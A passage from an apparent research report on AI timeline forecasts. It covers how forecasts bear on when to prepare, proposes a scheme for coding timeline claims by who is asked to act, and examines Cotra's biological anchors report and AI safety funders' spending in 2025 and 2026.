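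The weakness of this last example is that the winner would also have little reason to keep its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse specify a binding agreement, but qualify this with "in principle at least", and nobody yet knows how to bind a country that has superintelligence. The agreement would be worth negotiating early only if it came with a means of enforcement that the winner could not remove. Their argument about terms of office is stronger, because it requires only that the people in power have some influence on how AI is used.

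The formula can account for possible help from AI. If AI will soon make a task cheap, waiting saves more. If AI, once it arrives, could also do the task in time, being ready beforehand is worth less. Neither effect is likely to be large for the inspection agency. AI might help inspectors examine models, but a legislature would still have to give them the right to enter a company's offices.

### How much the exact date matters

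Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think people should spend much less time on timelines. They argue that for years the danger has been close enough to justify action, and that a plan that changes with every new forecast was probably a bad one. They have also seen people abandon promising projects that might have succeeded by 2029 for worse, hurried ones.

This is right for many decisions. Suppose waiting saves 3 units. Ana gains 10 units by starting now, and she would still start now if new evidence reduced that gain to 8. Ben gains only 4 units, so losing 2 would reverse his decision. A more precise forecast is most useful to people like Ben, whose choice is close, and to anyone considering an action with large downsides.

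The case for a pause, one such action, depends more on timelines than these campaigners suggest. If nobody could build dangerous AI for another 40 years, a pause that began today would forgo 40 years of benefits and might lapse before it had prevented anything. Forecasts can also help persuade officials. Campaigners may need no more evidence that AI could soon be dangerous, but many officials do not yet accept this, and a well-supported forecast may get their attention.

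Timelines matter least for measures that impose little burden and are widely useful. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025, is a joint statement by people with very different expectations. Three people who wrote *AI 2027* gave medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that could do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Arvind Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor expected people to remain better than the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. All of them wanted AI companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test AI systems, and governments to acquire more technical expertise and watch for a secret intelligence explosion. These measures would be much less burdensome than a halt to AI development, so they can be worthwhile even if transformative AI is unlikely to arrive soon.

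Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025) that before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, people with "short" timelines thought very advanced AI might be 10 or 20 years away and wanted to start preparing. People with "long" timelines saw no sign that it would arrive in the next 30 years and considered preparation premature. By 2025, many people who called their timelines long were predicting human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, the forecast their opponents had once used to argue for immediate preparation.

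Toner's observation is a strong reply to anyone who uses a ten-year forecast as a reason to do nothing. A project that takes ten years gains most from an early start if AI is likely to arrive soon after it is finished. People who expect AI in 10 to 20 years may therefore have a better reason to begin such a project than people who expect it in three.

The best response to Toner is that opinion shifted mainly among people who follow AI closely, and they may have influenced one another. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, for instance, still expected AGI no earlier than about 2050. Someone who accepts that date should still consider the chance that AGI arrives much earlier. The shift in opinion also does not show that any particular preparation would work.

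Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that people should plan for a wide range of dates, because informed experts disagree and most of them are very uncertain themselves. One example is a book that would take about five years to be written and published and to have an effect. Ord puts the chance that transformative AI arrives within that time at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have had and may still be the author's best option.

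One could object that early arrival deserves more than its share of attention. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on the risks, society will be less prepared, and today's plans will fit the circumstances better. Ord largely accepts this, and told Wiblin that governments still give too little weight to early arrival. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may give it too much. The writer Tsvi similarly thinks in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* that people in the field overemphasise plans that help only if AGI arrives within ten years.

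Ord's solution is for different people to specialise in different dates. This suits a large community better than a single official who has to divide one budget among the possibilities. Ord also warns against choosing whichever date is most convenient, which a broad forecast makes tempting. For example, a minister who hears "next year or after 2040" still has to prepare for next year.

### Acting without agreed probabilities

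The formula needs numbers that may not exist. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. Insurers can price car insurance because they have records of millions of accidents, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no similar past cases and no precise model, so they rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more.

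The value of being ready is just as uncertain. If waiting saves 3 units and readiness is worth 100, the government should start when the chance that AI arrives in the critical two years is above 3 percent. The threshold rises to 30 percent if readiness is worth only 10 units, and falls to 0.3 percent if it is worth 1,000. A government that does not know which figure is right could justify almost any decision. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a policy may have the opposite of its intended effect. For example, restricting powerful AI to a few companies might make it easier to monitor but leave society dependent on those companies' security.

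They therefore recommend resilience, which means improving society's ability to limit and recover from harm, whatever causes it. Most of their suggestions are "no regret" policies that should help however AI develops, such as funding research on its risks, protecting whistleblowers and building early-warning systems. They also point out that AI causes harm mainly when people deploy it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they conclude that people can worry less about how fast AI's abilities improve, because there will be many opportunities to intervene between a new ability and its effects on society.

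The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) replies that a government cannot avoid judging probabilities by declining to state them. In early March 2020, some commentators thought it too speculative to assume that the new coronavirus would spread around the world as it had in Wuhan. Governments that waited for proof were in effect betting that it would not spread that way. The group also argues that a distant crisis can justify early action, citing climate change and antibiotic resistance, which would be easier to deal with now if people had started decades ago.

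COVID-19 is a convenient example because the people who worried about it turned out to be right. The AI Futures Project itself mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, which came to nothing. But its main point is right. Being very unsure whether something is dangerous is no reason to treat it as safe. Narayanan and Kapoor do not quite recommend treating AI as safe, since many of their resilience measures would also help against the risks they consider speculative.

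The two sides differ more sharply over measures that would help in one future and do harm in another. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to promote competition, partly by encouraging companies to release open models, which anyone can download and run. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they advise governments to be cautious and ready to change course. That advice works only if governments are warned early enough for the change to take effect. They cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already copied, although they can amend a competition law within a few years.

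## Sorting claims by who is asked to act

People use similar forecasts of AI timelines to ask a student to change careers, an investor to buy shares, a company to publish its safety tests, or a government to give inspectors the right to enter an AI company's offices, which only a government can do. Each request needs different evidence. One way to compare them is to collect statements about AI timelines and tag each one with the kind of actor the speaker wants to act.

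### What a plain list of dates hides

Collections of AI forecasts mainly record who predicted what, and when. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, commissioned one such list of public predictions about human-level AI. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is an edited version with 65 entries. It groups the forecasters into AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else. In predictions made since 2000, the median predicted date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers.

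People on the list who volunteered a prediction also seem to give earlier dates than people who answer a survey. AI Impacts put the difference between similar groups at roughly a decade, although only about half of the surveys it checked showed a difference. It suggested that people with "exciting things to say or strong agendas" may be more likely to volunteer predictions.

The list doesn't record what each speaker wanted, so it can't be used to test the part about agendas. AI Impacts used age data to test the suspicion that forecasters tend to place the arrival of AI within their own lifetimes, and found almost no correlation between age and predicted wait (−0.017). If the list also recorded what each speaker asked for, researchers could similarly check whether people who ask for money or a new law give earlier dates than people who ask for nothing.

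Reducing a forecast to a date can also change its meaning. A reader of *2025 in AI predictions*, a list on the forum LessWrong, asked why a forecast by Forethought was given the year 2035. The reader understood Forethought to have predicted a century of progress within a decade of transformative AI arriving, whenever that might be. If the reader was right, the list had put a date on a forecast that was only about the speed of progress.

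### From three levels to five

Van Lente's theory of how promises become requirements is a starting point for sorting the requests. In *Promising technology* (1993), he studied expectations at three levels. The micro level was a single research project at the chemical company AKZO, where expectations shaped the agenda and protected the work. The meso level was the field of membrane technology. He called the third level cultural and illustrated it with the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. Borup and Konrad use the more familiar word "macro" for national policy.

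These levels describe where an expectation has its effects, which may differ from where the speaker wants action. A belief shared across the whole membrane field, for example, could put pressure on one manager to start one project. Sorting requests works better with five levels, defined by the addressee, the actor whom the speaker asks to act:

- **Individual:** a donor, student, employee or voter, who can often act without anyone's permission.
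- **Organisation:** one company, laboratory, university or charity.
- **Industry or research field:** several organisations that have to act together, such as all the companies building the most capable models.
- **National government:** a legislature, ministry or regulator, including those of a state or city.
- **International community:** two or more governments that have to agree, or a body they have set up.

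This report splits the micro level into individuals and organisations because a person can change jobs in a month, while a company may need its board's approval. It splits the macro level into national and international action because a government can enforce a law at home, but no authority can make every country accept a treaty. Van Lente's cultural level has no equivalent here because a speaker who only wants society to take AI more seriously is not asking anyone to do anything specific.

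The Institute for Law & AI's *Advanced AI Governance* covers a similar range of proposals, from safety practices inside laboratories to new domestic institutions to agreements between countries.

When a speaker doesn't say who should act, a coder can choose the lowest level that could carry out the request in full. A request to publish a company's safety tests belongs to the organisation level, because the company can do this itself. A request to slow the whole frontier of AI belongs to the industry level, because one company cannot do this alone. A government can train its own inspectors, but it cannot impose a worldwide halt by itself, so a request for a halt belongs to a level above national government.

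This rule depends on the coder's own view of what is feasible. For example, a coder who thinks the United States could stop dangerous AI by controlling the chip supply would classify a call for a halt as addressed to national government. Coders should therefore use the rule only when the speaker doesn't make clear who should act, and mark the result as inferred.

### What each record contains

Researchers who study political protest have long had a method for recording demands. Koopmans, Statham and colleagues, in *Codebook for the Content Analysis of Political Claims-Making*, divide a demand into five parts: who makes it, how they make it, whom they address, what should happen, and who would be affected. In one of their examples, a Turkish community organisation calls on the government to have schools offer Turkish as a second foreign language, which would affect pupils with Turkish roots.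 The codebook excludes statements that only report a fact, such as a rise in the number of asylum seekers. By the same reasoning, Erdil's median forecast of 2040 for full automation is not a demand.

A record of a timeline claim needs nine fields. The first is the speaker and their role when making the claim. Koopmans and colleagues would code the German politician Gerhard Schröder as government when a newspaper called him chancellor, and as a political party when it called him party chairman. An AI company's chief executive may likewise speak for the company or as a private citizen.

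The next three fields are the milestone, its date and the stated probability. Coders should copy the speaker's words before interpreting them. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong describes having to decide whether "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date. When a speaker gave a range, Armstrong sometimes used its midpoint. AI Impacts noted that this could place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" some 50 years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same thing. The wording of the milestone matters too because, as Sarma and colleagues note, different definitions of AGI have different implications for strategy.

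The audience is whoever hears or reads the claim, and the addressee is whoever is asked to act. These are often different people, as when a campaigner tells podcast listeners that Congress should pass a law. The requested action should be specific enough that someone can later check whether the addressee took it.

The deadline is the latest time the action would still help, which is usually earlier than the forecast date. If AI may arrive in six years and an inspection agency takes four years to set up, the government has two years to start. Speakers often give only the forecast date and leave listeners to work out the deadline.

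The last field records who gains if the addressee complies. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that hype always benefits some actors and harms others. But nearly everyone would gain from an action that prevented a real catastrophe, so it is more informative to ask who would gain even if the forecast were wrong. For example, the staff of an early-warning programme would still have been employed if the danger never came.

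Requests for laws have both an addressee, who is asked to act, and a target, who would have to obey the law. "Target" is the term used in MIT's *AI Governance Map*, which uses a language model to identify who proposes, enforces, monitors and must obey the rules in about 1,000 governance documents. When someone asks a legislature to restrict AI companies, the legislature is the addressee and the companies are the target. A coder who confuses the two will record a demand on government as a demand on industry.

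MIT's map is the closest existing scheme for AI, but it covers governance documents rather than forecasts, and most of those documents come from the American federal government. No published scheme seems to tag AI timeline claims by the level of whoever is asked to act. The five levels, the rule for inferring them and the question about gains from a mistaken forecast are therefore new, and nobody has tested them on a large collection of claims.

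### Six statements

The six statements below illustrate the coding. One is from MIRI's *The Problem*, as quoted in *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025), which compares three influential texts about AI. The last column gives inferred interests, not motives. The table omits deadlines because all of them would have to be inferred.

| Speaker | Forecast | Action requested | Audience | Level and addressee | Who gains even if the forecast is wrong |
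|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | Transformative AI within about five years; about a one-in-five chance | Plan for a wide range of dates | Forethought's readers | Individual: people who work on AI risk | People whose projects take years |
| Authors of the joint statement in Asterisk | AI better than people at virtually everything; three authors' medians are 2030, 2033 and 2035, while two others expect people to stay ahead in many jobs for at least 50 years | Disclose safety measures | Asterisk's readers | Organisation: each AI company | The companies' outside critics |
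| Dario Amodei | AI "could" cure most major diseases within five to ten years; no probability | "We Must Pace the Frontier" | Readers of a public essay | Industry (inferred): companies building the most capable models | Companies that are behind, if only the leaders slow down |
| More than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio | AI could carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028; tentative | Prepare for an intelligence explosion | Readers of a public paper | National government: each government | Officials and researchers hired to prepare |
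| MIRI, in Oldenburg and Papyshev | Superintelligence "will be able to destroy us"; no date in this passage | Halt or strictly regulate AI development | Readers of a public statement | International community: governments acting together | Groups that work on AI risk, including MIRI |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Misaligned AIs "running the show in a couple years"; "probably" | "we substantially slow down the AI companies" | Podcast listeners | Unclear: "we" | Workers whose jobs AI would have taken |

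Ord, the 20 researchers and Kokotajlo all mention something that could happen within about five years, so their claims would look similar in a list of dates. But Ord wants people to avoid relying on any one date, the researchers want governments to prepare, and Kokotajlo wants someone to slow the companies down. A reader could accept all three dates and agree with only one of the requests.

In the joint statement, by contrast, people who disagree by decades about when transformative AI will arrive ask AI companies for the same thing. Amodei's forecast of cures does not support his call to slow down, which depends on a separate argument about risk.

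Six statements chosen as illustrations cannot show which level speakers address most often, or whether requests to governments come with earlier forecast dates. Answering those questions would require a large sample of statements, selected without regard to the forecast date or the request.

### Hard cases

The most common difficulty is the phrase "we must act", which doesn't specify who "we" is. The coder should first look for a named actor nearby, and then ask who could carry out the action. Neither step shows who Kokotajlo means by "we", so the coder should enter "unclear". A large number of unclear entries would itself be a finding, because people can easily ignore a request that doesn't say who should act.

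When a claim has no addressee, Koopmans and colleagues' broader measure uses the actor whom the speaker criticises instead. This often works in politics, where people tend to criticise the officials they want to influence, but it can mislead for AI. MIRI complains that laboratories and researchers are "not approaching this problem in an effective and serious way". Taken alone, that sentence would count as a demand on the industry, but elsewhere in the same text MIRI asks governments to act together.

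The scheme for classifying immigration claims also includes only organisations and institutions as addressees, which suits its subject because those claims are mostly about what the state should do. A scheme for AI timelines has to drop this restriction, because it would exclude every appeal to donors and to people choosing careers.

Some statements are addressed to more than one actor. *Deliverable 3.1* (2014), another codebook for political claims, uses the single claim as its unit, which resolves most such cases. The joint statement in Asterisk contains two requests, one for companies to disclose their safety measures and one for governments to acquire technical expertise. Each request needs its own record, and the table includes only the first. If a speaker makes the same request of both companies and governments, one record can include both levels.

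A speaker may also address one group in the hope that another will overhear. Suppose a chief executive tells a parliamentary committee that AGI is three years away and asks for faster permits for power stations. Investors will hear about it too, and may conclude that the company's shares are cheap. The coder should enter the government as the addressee, because it received the request, and list investors under the audience. Listing them as a second addressee would need evidence beyond the coder's own suspicion, such as the company repeating the testimony in its next presentation to shareholders.

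Finally, a speaker may use a forecast to explain a decision already made. Koopmans and colleagues note that governments can often decide without asking anyone. A company that moves staff to safety research because it expects AGI soon also acts without asking anyone. Its announcement belongs in the collection, with the company listed as both speaker and addressee, because it shows a forecast leading to action.

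### Whether two coders would agree

If two people read the same statements and assign different levels, the tags reflect the readers' judgment more than the statements' content. To check for this, two coders usually tag the statements independently and then calculate Cohen's kappa, which measures how far their agreement exceeds the level expected by chance.

In this invented example, two coders each assign 100 statements to the five levels and agree on 80, so the observed agreement is 0.80. The first coder chose national government 50 times, organisation 30 times, industry 10 times, and individual and international community 5 times each. The second coder's figures, in the same order, were 50, 28, 10, 6 and 6. If both had handed out those labels at random, they would both have chosen national government for 0.50 × 0.50, or 25 percent, of the statements. Adding the other levels gives the chance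 agreement:

(0.50 × 0.50) + (0.30 × 0.28) + (0.10 × 0.10) + (0.05 × 0.06) + (0.05 × 0.06) = 0.35.

Kappa divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was possible:

(0.80 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) = 0.45 / 0.65 ≈ 0.69.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when coders give most statements the same label. If the coders only had to decide whether each statement addressed a national government, and each said yes 85 percent of the time, they would agree on 74.5 percent of the statements by chance. The same observed agreement of 0.80 would then give a kappa of only about 0.22.

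Researchers often describe a value near 0.69 as good. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) reports 0.69 on 11 interviews and calls it "substantial agreement". The team had discussed disagreements and revised its codebook four times in three weeks, so coders who weren't part of those discussions might agree less, even with the finished codebook.

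Kappa also doesn't show the direction of the errors. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared a human's and a language model's judgements of whether 3,000 items from people's use of AI were political. They agreed on 85 percent, a kappa of about 0.70. But the model labelled 355 items political that the human did not, and missed only 99 that the human had counted, so the political share was 43 percent by the human's labels and 51 percent by the model's. If the coder changed, a similar error in the tags could make it look as though forecasters were turning to governments when they were not.

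The same work reports a kappa of 0.80 between two language models. Two models may agree because they make the same mistakes, so a large project that uses models to code statements still needs a sample coded by humans for comparison. Where one record can have several levels, coders should calculate kappa separately for each level, treating it as a yes-or-no question.

Coders who know who is speaking may also let their expectations influence how they code a claim. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), which analyses speeches about AI and work in 33 parliaments, guards against this by hiding the speaker's party from the language model that codes the speeches. The model records whether a speech treats AI as a threat, an opportunity or both, and whether it calls for measures such as regulation, investment, training or compensation. Hiding the speaker is harder with timeline claims, because the meaning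 of "we" depends on whether the speaker is, for example, a company's chief executive or a senator. A reasonable compromise is to show coders the speaker's role but hide the name.

### Close reading and counting

Fixed fields make statements easy to compare but leave out much of what makes them persuasive. Oldenburg and Papyshev asked the same open questions about three texts: MIRI's *The Problem*, the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on present harms. The questions covered what future each text describes, who wins and loses in it, how AI fits into the history of technology, and whether people can still change its course.

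Parts of the answers would not fit in a field for dates or addressees. Andreessen treats optimism as a moral duty and dismisses critics as Luddites or communists, which discourages readers from asking for regulation. DAIR treats refusing a harmful system as an achievement. Because the comparison uses only one text for each group, it cannot show how much the members of a group differ.

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, combines close reading with counting to study 14 texts that AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. Pérez-Urbina first identifies each text's main point and likely audience, such as peers, possible followers or adversaries, and then tags individual sentences for excessive trust in technology. The executives' views differed widely and became more polarised after the launch of ChatGPT. However, identifying a text's likely audience does not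 establish who is being asked to act. One of the sample sentences, for example, is a promise that technology will bring "prosperity for all mankind" and contains no request.

*Mapping Technological Futures* (Skórski, Landowska and Rajda, 2025) used software to sort about 1.5 million posts by 400 technology influencers into 100 topics and to score their emotions. Hope outweighed anxiety overall. This method can track changes in mood across a large collection, but a hopeful score for a post about AI doesn't show whether its writer wants readers to invest, learn programming or do nothing.

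Recording the requested action can also test the conclusions of a close reading. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three of the movements they study present the path of technology as predetermined, which narrows the choices that policymakers consider. Yet MIRI asks governments to halt AI development, which would be pointless if nothing could stop it, and Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves say that DAIR sees AI as something people can reshape or reject. Their argument fits Andreessen's manifesto better. MIRI is more accurately described as claiming that disaster is likely unless governments act together, which leaves the outcome up to them.

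## Forecasts addressed to donors and people choosing careers

Donors and students can act on a timeline forecast without anyone's permission, so charities and career advisers that expect transformative AI soon often appeal to them directly. The largest donor in AI safety is Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until 2025 and funded mostly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its staff have written at length about how timelines affect their grants, so it is the best case for checking whether a forecast changed what a funder did.

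### What a date changes for a donor

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Ajeya Cotra explained the reasoning of Open Philanthropy, where she was then a researcher. She said the most important question was whether transformative AI had a chance in the tens of percent of arriving within 10 to 20 years. If so, the foundation could guess which institutions would build it and what kind of system they would use. It could then fund specific research and advocacy, and try to recruit people already studying machine learning.

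Cotra thought that if transformative AI was 40 to 80 years away, slow and broad projects would be more attractive, such as working with high-school students, building influence in political parties and teaching careful reasoning to a generation. The foundation would then want to reach people "whose kids might be AI researchers in 25, 30 years".

The choice between research, policy work and training depends on how long each project takes. A 16-year-old who joins a training programme in 2026 might finish a doctorate in about 2037, which is too late if transformative AI arrives in 2030 but early enough if it arrives in 2050. A short course for working engineers could be useful under either date. Policy work varies just as much in duration, from advising on this year's bill to founding a research institute.

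### The biological anchors method

Cotra posted *Draft report on AI timelines* in September 2020. It became known as the "biological anchors" report because it uses facts about brains and evolution to estimate when someone could afford to train a transformative AI.

Cotra started with the computing power of the human brain, which a colleague had estimated at roughly 10<sup>15</sup> basic operations per second. Human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones, so Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need to be about ten times as large.

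Cotra then estimated the total computation needed to train such a model. This depends on how long the model must run before it gets feedback on whether it has succeeded. Feedback is immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but may take ten minutes for one that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra used three versions of this estimate, ranging from about 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>38</sup> operations.

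Three further anchors were based on the computation a human brain performs in growing up (about 10<sup>24</sup> operations over 30 years), the computation in the brains of all our ancestors since the first animals with neurons, and the size of the human genome. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra spread 90 percent of the probability across the six anchors and kept 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

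Cotra then projected how fast computing would get cheaper, how fast better algorithms would reduce the amount needed, and how much companies would be willing to pay. The forecast date is when companies could afford the computing required. Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Forecasting transformative AI* that training a model on the hardest tasks would have cost around a million trillion dollars in 2021, far more than the world's total wealth. The method gave a chance of transformative AI of more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2055 and about 80 percent by 2100. Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy's work on these questions, agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but still valued the method for "bounding, not pinpointing" the date.

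The foundation cared most about the chance of an early arrival, but the estimate of that chance was one of the less stable results. Cotra told Filan that giving all six anchors equal weight hardly changed the median but greatly changed the probabilities for the next five and ten years.

Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI had moved from 2050 to 2040 by August 2022, as Stein-Perlman reported in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (2022). Convergence Analysis gives the new chances as 15 percent by 2030 and 35 percent by 2036. One reason for the change was that Cotra had lowered the threshold for transformative AI. AI that automated most AI research might be enough, because it could quickly produce AI that automated the rest of science. Cotra later told 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, that AI would probably outdo the best human experts at all remote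 computer work in the early 2030s. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra found that software forecasts made that January were already much too conservative.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, traces most of the error in Cotra's original report to its estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra was close on companies' spending and the price of computing, but expected algorithms to improve by about 30 percent a year, and they improved by about 200 percent. The 30 percent estimate came mainly from a single paper on image recognition, and Cotra had said it was the least researched part of the model.

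Correcting this and a few smaller errors raised the estimated growth in computation effectively available for training from 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold a year. If transformative AI required a trillion times more effective computation, reaching it would take about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. A donor who relied on the slower rate might therefore have had about ten fewer years than planned.

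### Whether the report moved money

In December 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy's long timelines and low risk estimates had controlled its funding. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff saying that Cotra's report represented the kind of view that would decide MIRI's chances of a grant, and asked for evidence to the contrary.

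Several people disputed this. One commenter on the forum LessWrong estimated that most of the foundation's AI safety money had gone to projects aimed at timelines shorter than 30 years. The commenter wrote that many staff had expected AI sooner than that, and that many also thought they could do more good in futures where it came early.

Both accounts rest largely on memory, and Yudkowsky's own organisation had an interest in the grants. A better test would compare the foundation's grants from before and after September 2020 by when each was supposed to produce results.

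Cotra's report seems mainly to have supported a bet the foundation had already made and helped it explain that bet to outsiders. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that transformative AI had at least a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years, and Cotra told Filan that before the report existed, the foundation was already betting on timelines of 10 to 20 years. When Cotra posted the draft, its conclusions were not yet the foundation's "institutional view". Cotra said the report would have changed the foundation's priorities more if it had found no plausible route to transformative AI within 30 years.

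Yudkowsky could still be right about a less direct effect. Applicants who believed the foundation expected AI around 2050 may have proposed slower or safer projects, and a list of grants would not show the ideas they left out.

### Giving now or investing to give later

A donor who wants to reduce the risks from AI can give money now or invest it and give later. Investing lets the money grow and gives the donor time to learn which projects work, but transformative AI may arrive before the donor has spent it.

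Suppose investments return 7 percent a year after inflation, and money does no good once transformative AI has arrived. A dollar invested for five years becomes $1.40. If p is the chance that transformative AI arrives in those five years, the expected value of waiting to donate is (1 − p) × $1.40, which is more than a dollar only if p is below about 29 percent. On Ord's estimate of about one in five, waiting would be worth $1.12, more than the dollar donated now.

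This comparison treats a donor's hundredth grant of the year as being as useful as the first. Donors usually fund the best projects first, so it makes sense to spread the money over several years. Suppose that each doubling of a year's spending does the same amount of extra good, and that AI has the same chance, h, of arriving in any year. If the donor spends c₀ this year, c₁ next year and so on, the total expected good is

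ln(c₀) + (1 − h) ln(c₁) + (1 − h)² ln(c₂) + …

The logarithm, ln, rises by the same amount with every doubling, and the powers of (1 − h) are the chances that AI has not yet arrived. The best plan is to spend the fraction h of the remaining money each year. The table applies this rule to a fund of $100 million.

| Chance of arrival each year | Median wait | Best spending in the first year | Fund after five years, if AI has not arrived |
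|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | $2 million | $127 million |
| 10% | 7 years | $10 million | $83 million |
| 20% | 3 years | $20 million | $46 million |

A donor who moves from the first forecast to the last should spend ten times as much this year. The return on investments does not affect the best spending rate here, because a higher return makes waiting more worthwhile but also leaves more money for later years. These two effects cancel out here, though they might not under other assumptions.

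Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) explains why the foundation is not waiting for an expected wave of new donors. Charities need time to hire, plan and grow, so "resources received today are worth more than resources arriving in two years". By giving now, the foundation hopes to build organisations that can use the new donors' money well. Money is also scarcer now than it will be if those donors bring billions of dollars.

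Donors who expect AI soon also have a reason to invest, because shares in AI companies may rise as it approaches. One commenter in the discussion that Yudkowsky started noted that some of Open Philanthropy's advisers had made unusually high returns by betting on faster progress than the markets expected. But gains that come only a year before transformative AI would be too late to fund research that takes five years.

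Even a donor who wants to act quickly will hold some money back. In *AMA* (2021), Cotra described trying to estimate how much the foundation's "last long-termist dollar" could reduce the risk of catastrophe. A project that does less good per dollar than that last dollar should not get a grant now, however urgent the situation.

### What funders said and spent in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. The first reason it gave was that transformative AI might arrive within the next few years. The head of this work had come to expect it sooner because of rapid progress, AI agents that write software, AI companies' revenue and personal experience of using AI. He or she added that most of the grants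 would be worth making even if transformative AI is a long way off.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares the main funders, though many of its figures are best guesses and it may count some money twice. The table uses Coefficient Giving's own figures for its funding and the bulletin's figures for the other funders.

| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
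| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

Shorter timelines cannot account for all of this growth. The OpenAI Foundation had new money to give because it took its present form, with a large stake in OpenAI, only in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which depends on the investor Jaan Tallinn, had access to the same forecasts but planned no increase. Coefficient Giving was also greatly expanding its grants for global health and farm animal welfare, neither of which becomes more urgent because AGI may be near.

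Coefficient Giving shows some sign of a shift towards AI. Its AI safety commitments rose by 109 percent in 2025, while its total giving rose by "over 50%", according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Timelines could explain the difference, but so could better proposals or new donors especially interested in AI.

Changes in how the foundation works are better evidence that forecasts mattered. It set up a team to plan for transformative AI arriving within a few years. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a hiring post from May, its staff wrote that as their timelines shortened, they had moved from waiting for applications towards finding people to start new organisations. They closed an open call for proposals to make time for this. An increase in wealth would not explain that choice, although the evidence is still the foundation's own account.

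According to the hiring post, a shortage of grantmakers may also keep a forecast from turning into grants. Each new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and without that person the money would usually stay in an account for another year. By the later announcement, the foundation had cut the approvals needed for a typical grant to one person besides the investigator, and had approved a $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. It had also made its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

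### From "AGI by 2030" to a new career

In 2025 Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, published a case for AGI by 2030 as the first chapter of a guide to helping AI go well. Todd argued that spending on computing power and research cannot keep growing at the current rate much beyond 2030, so AI will either become extremely powerful by about then or start to improve more slowly. If this is right, the next few years are unusually important, and someone who could contribute now should hesitate before spending a decade on qualifications.

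Todd also expected the argument to affect readers. When asked the chapter's purpose, he said that people who want to help need to understand the situation, and that in his experience nothing was more likely to make people take the risks seriously than believing that powerful AI might come soon. He also thought it better to state his actual views than to tailor the message. Some readers objected that the chapter opened with forecasts by the heads of AI companies, who benefit from forecasting early dates. Todd replied that he gave those forecasts some weight but did not rest the argument on them.

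In *It's Crunch Time*, a rebroadcast of the 80,000 Hours interview with Cotra, the host of The Cognitive Revolution podcast urged listeners to get off the sidelines "sooner rather than later" and suggested 80,000 Hours' free career advice.

One objection to such appeals is that the person who changes career bears most of the loss if the date is wrong. A medical student might drop out in 2026 for a research job that depends on a two-year grant. That may prove a good choice if AGI arrives in 2030, but if it arrives in 2050, the student has given up a secure profession and may have to start again at 28. The funder has lost two years' salary on one of several hundred grants. Coefficient Giving can hedge by having one team plan for short timelines and others for a range of dates, but a student choosing a single career can't hedge this way.

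Applicants also risk never getting the job, since a shortage of exceptional candidates does not mean that a typical applicant has a good chance. The May hiring post said the next recruits would be among the most influential people in AI safety, and the deadline had been extended because too few people had applied. A commenter complained that organisations in the field plead for applicants and then reject thousands of able people. The foundation's staff replied that some roles suited new graduates and named four people as examples. Another commenter pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford.

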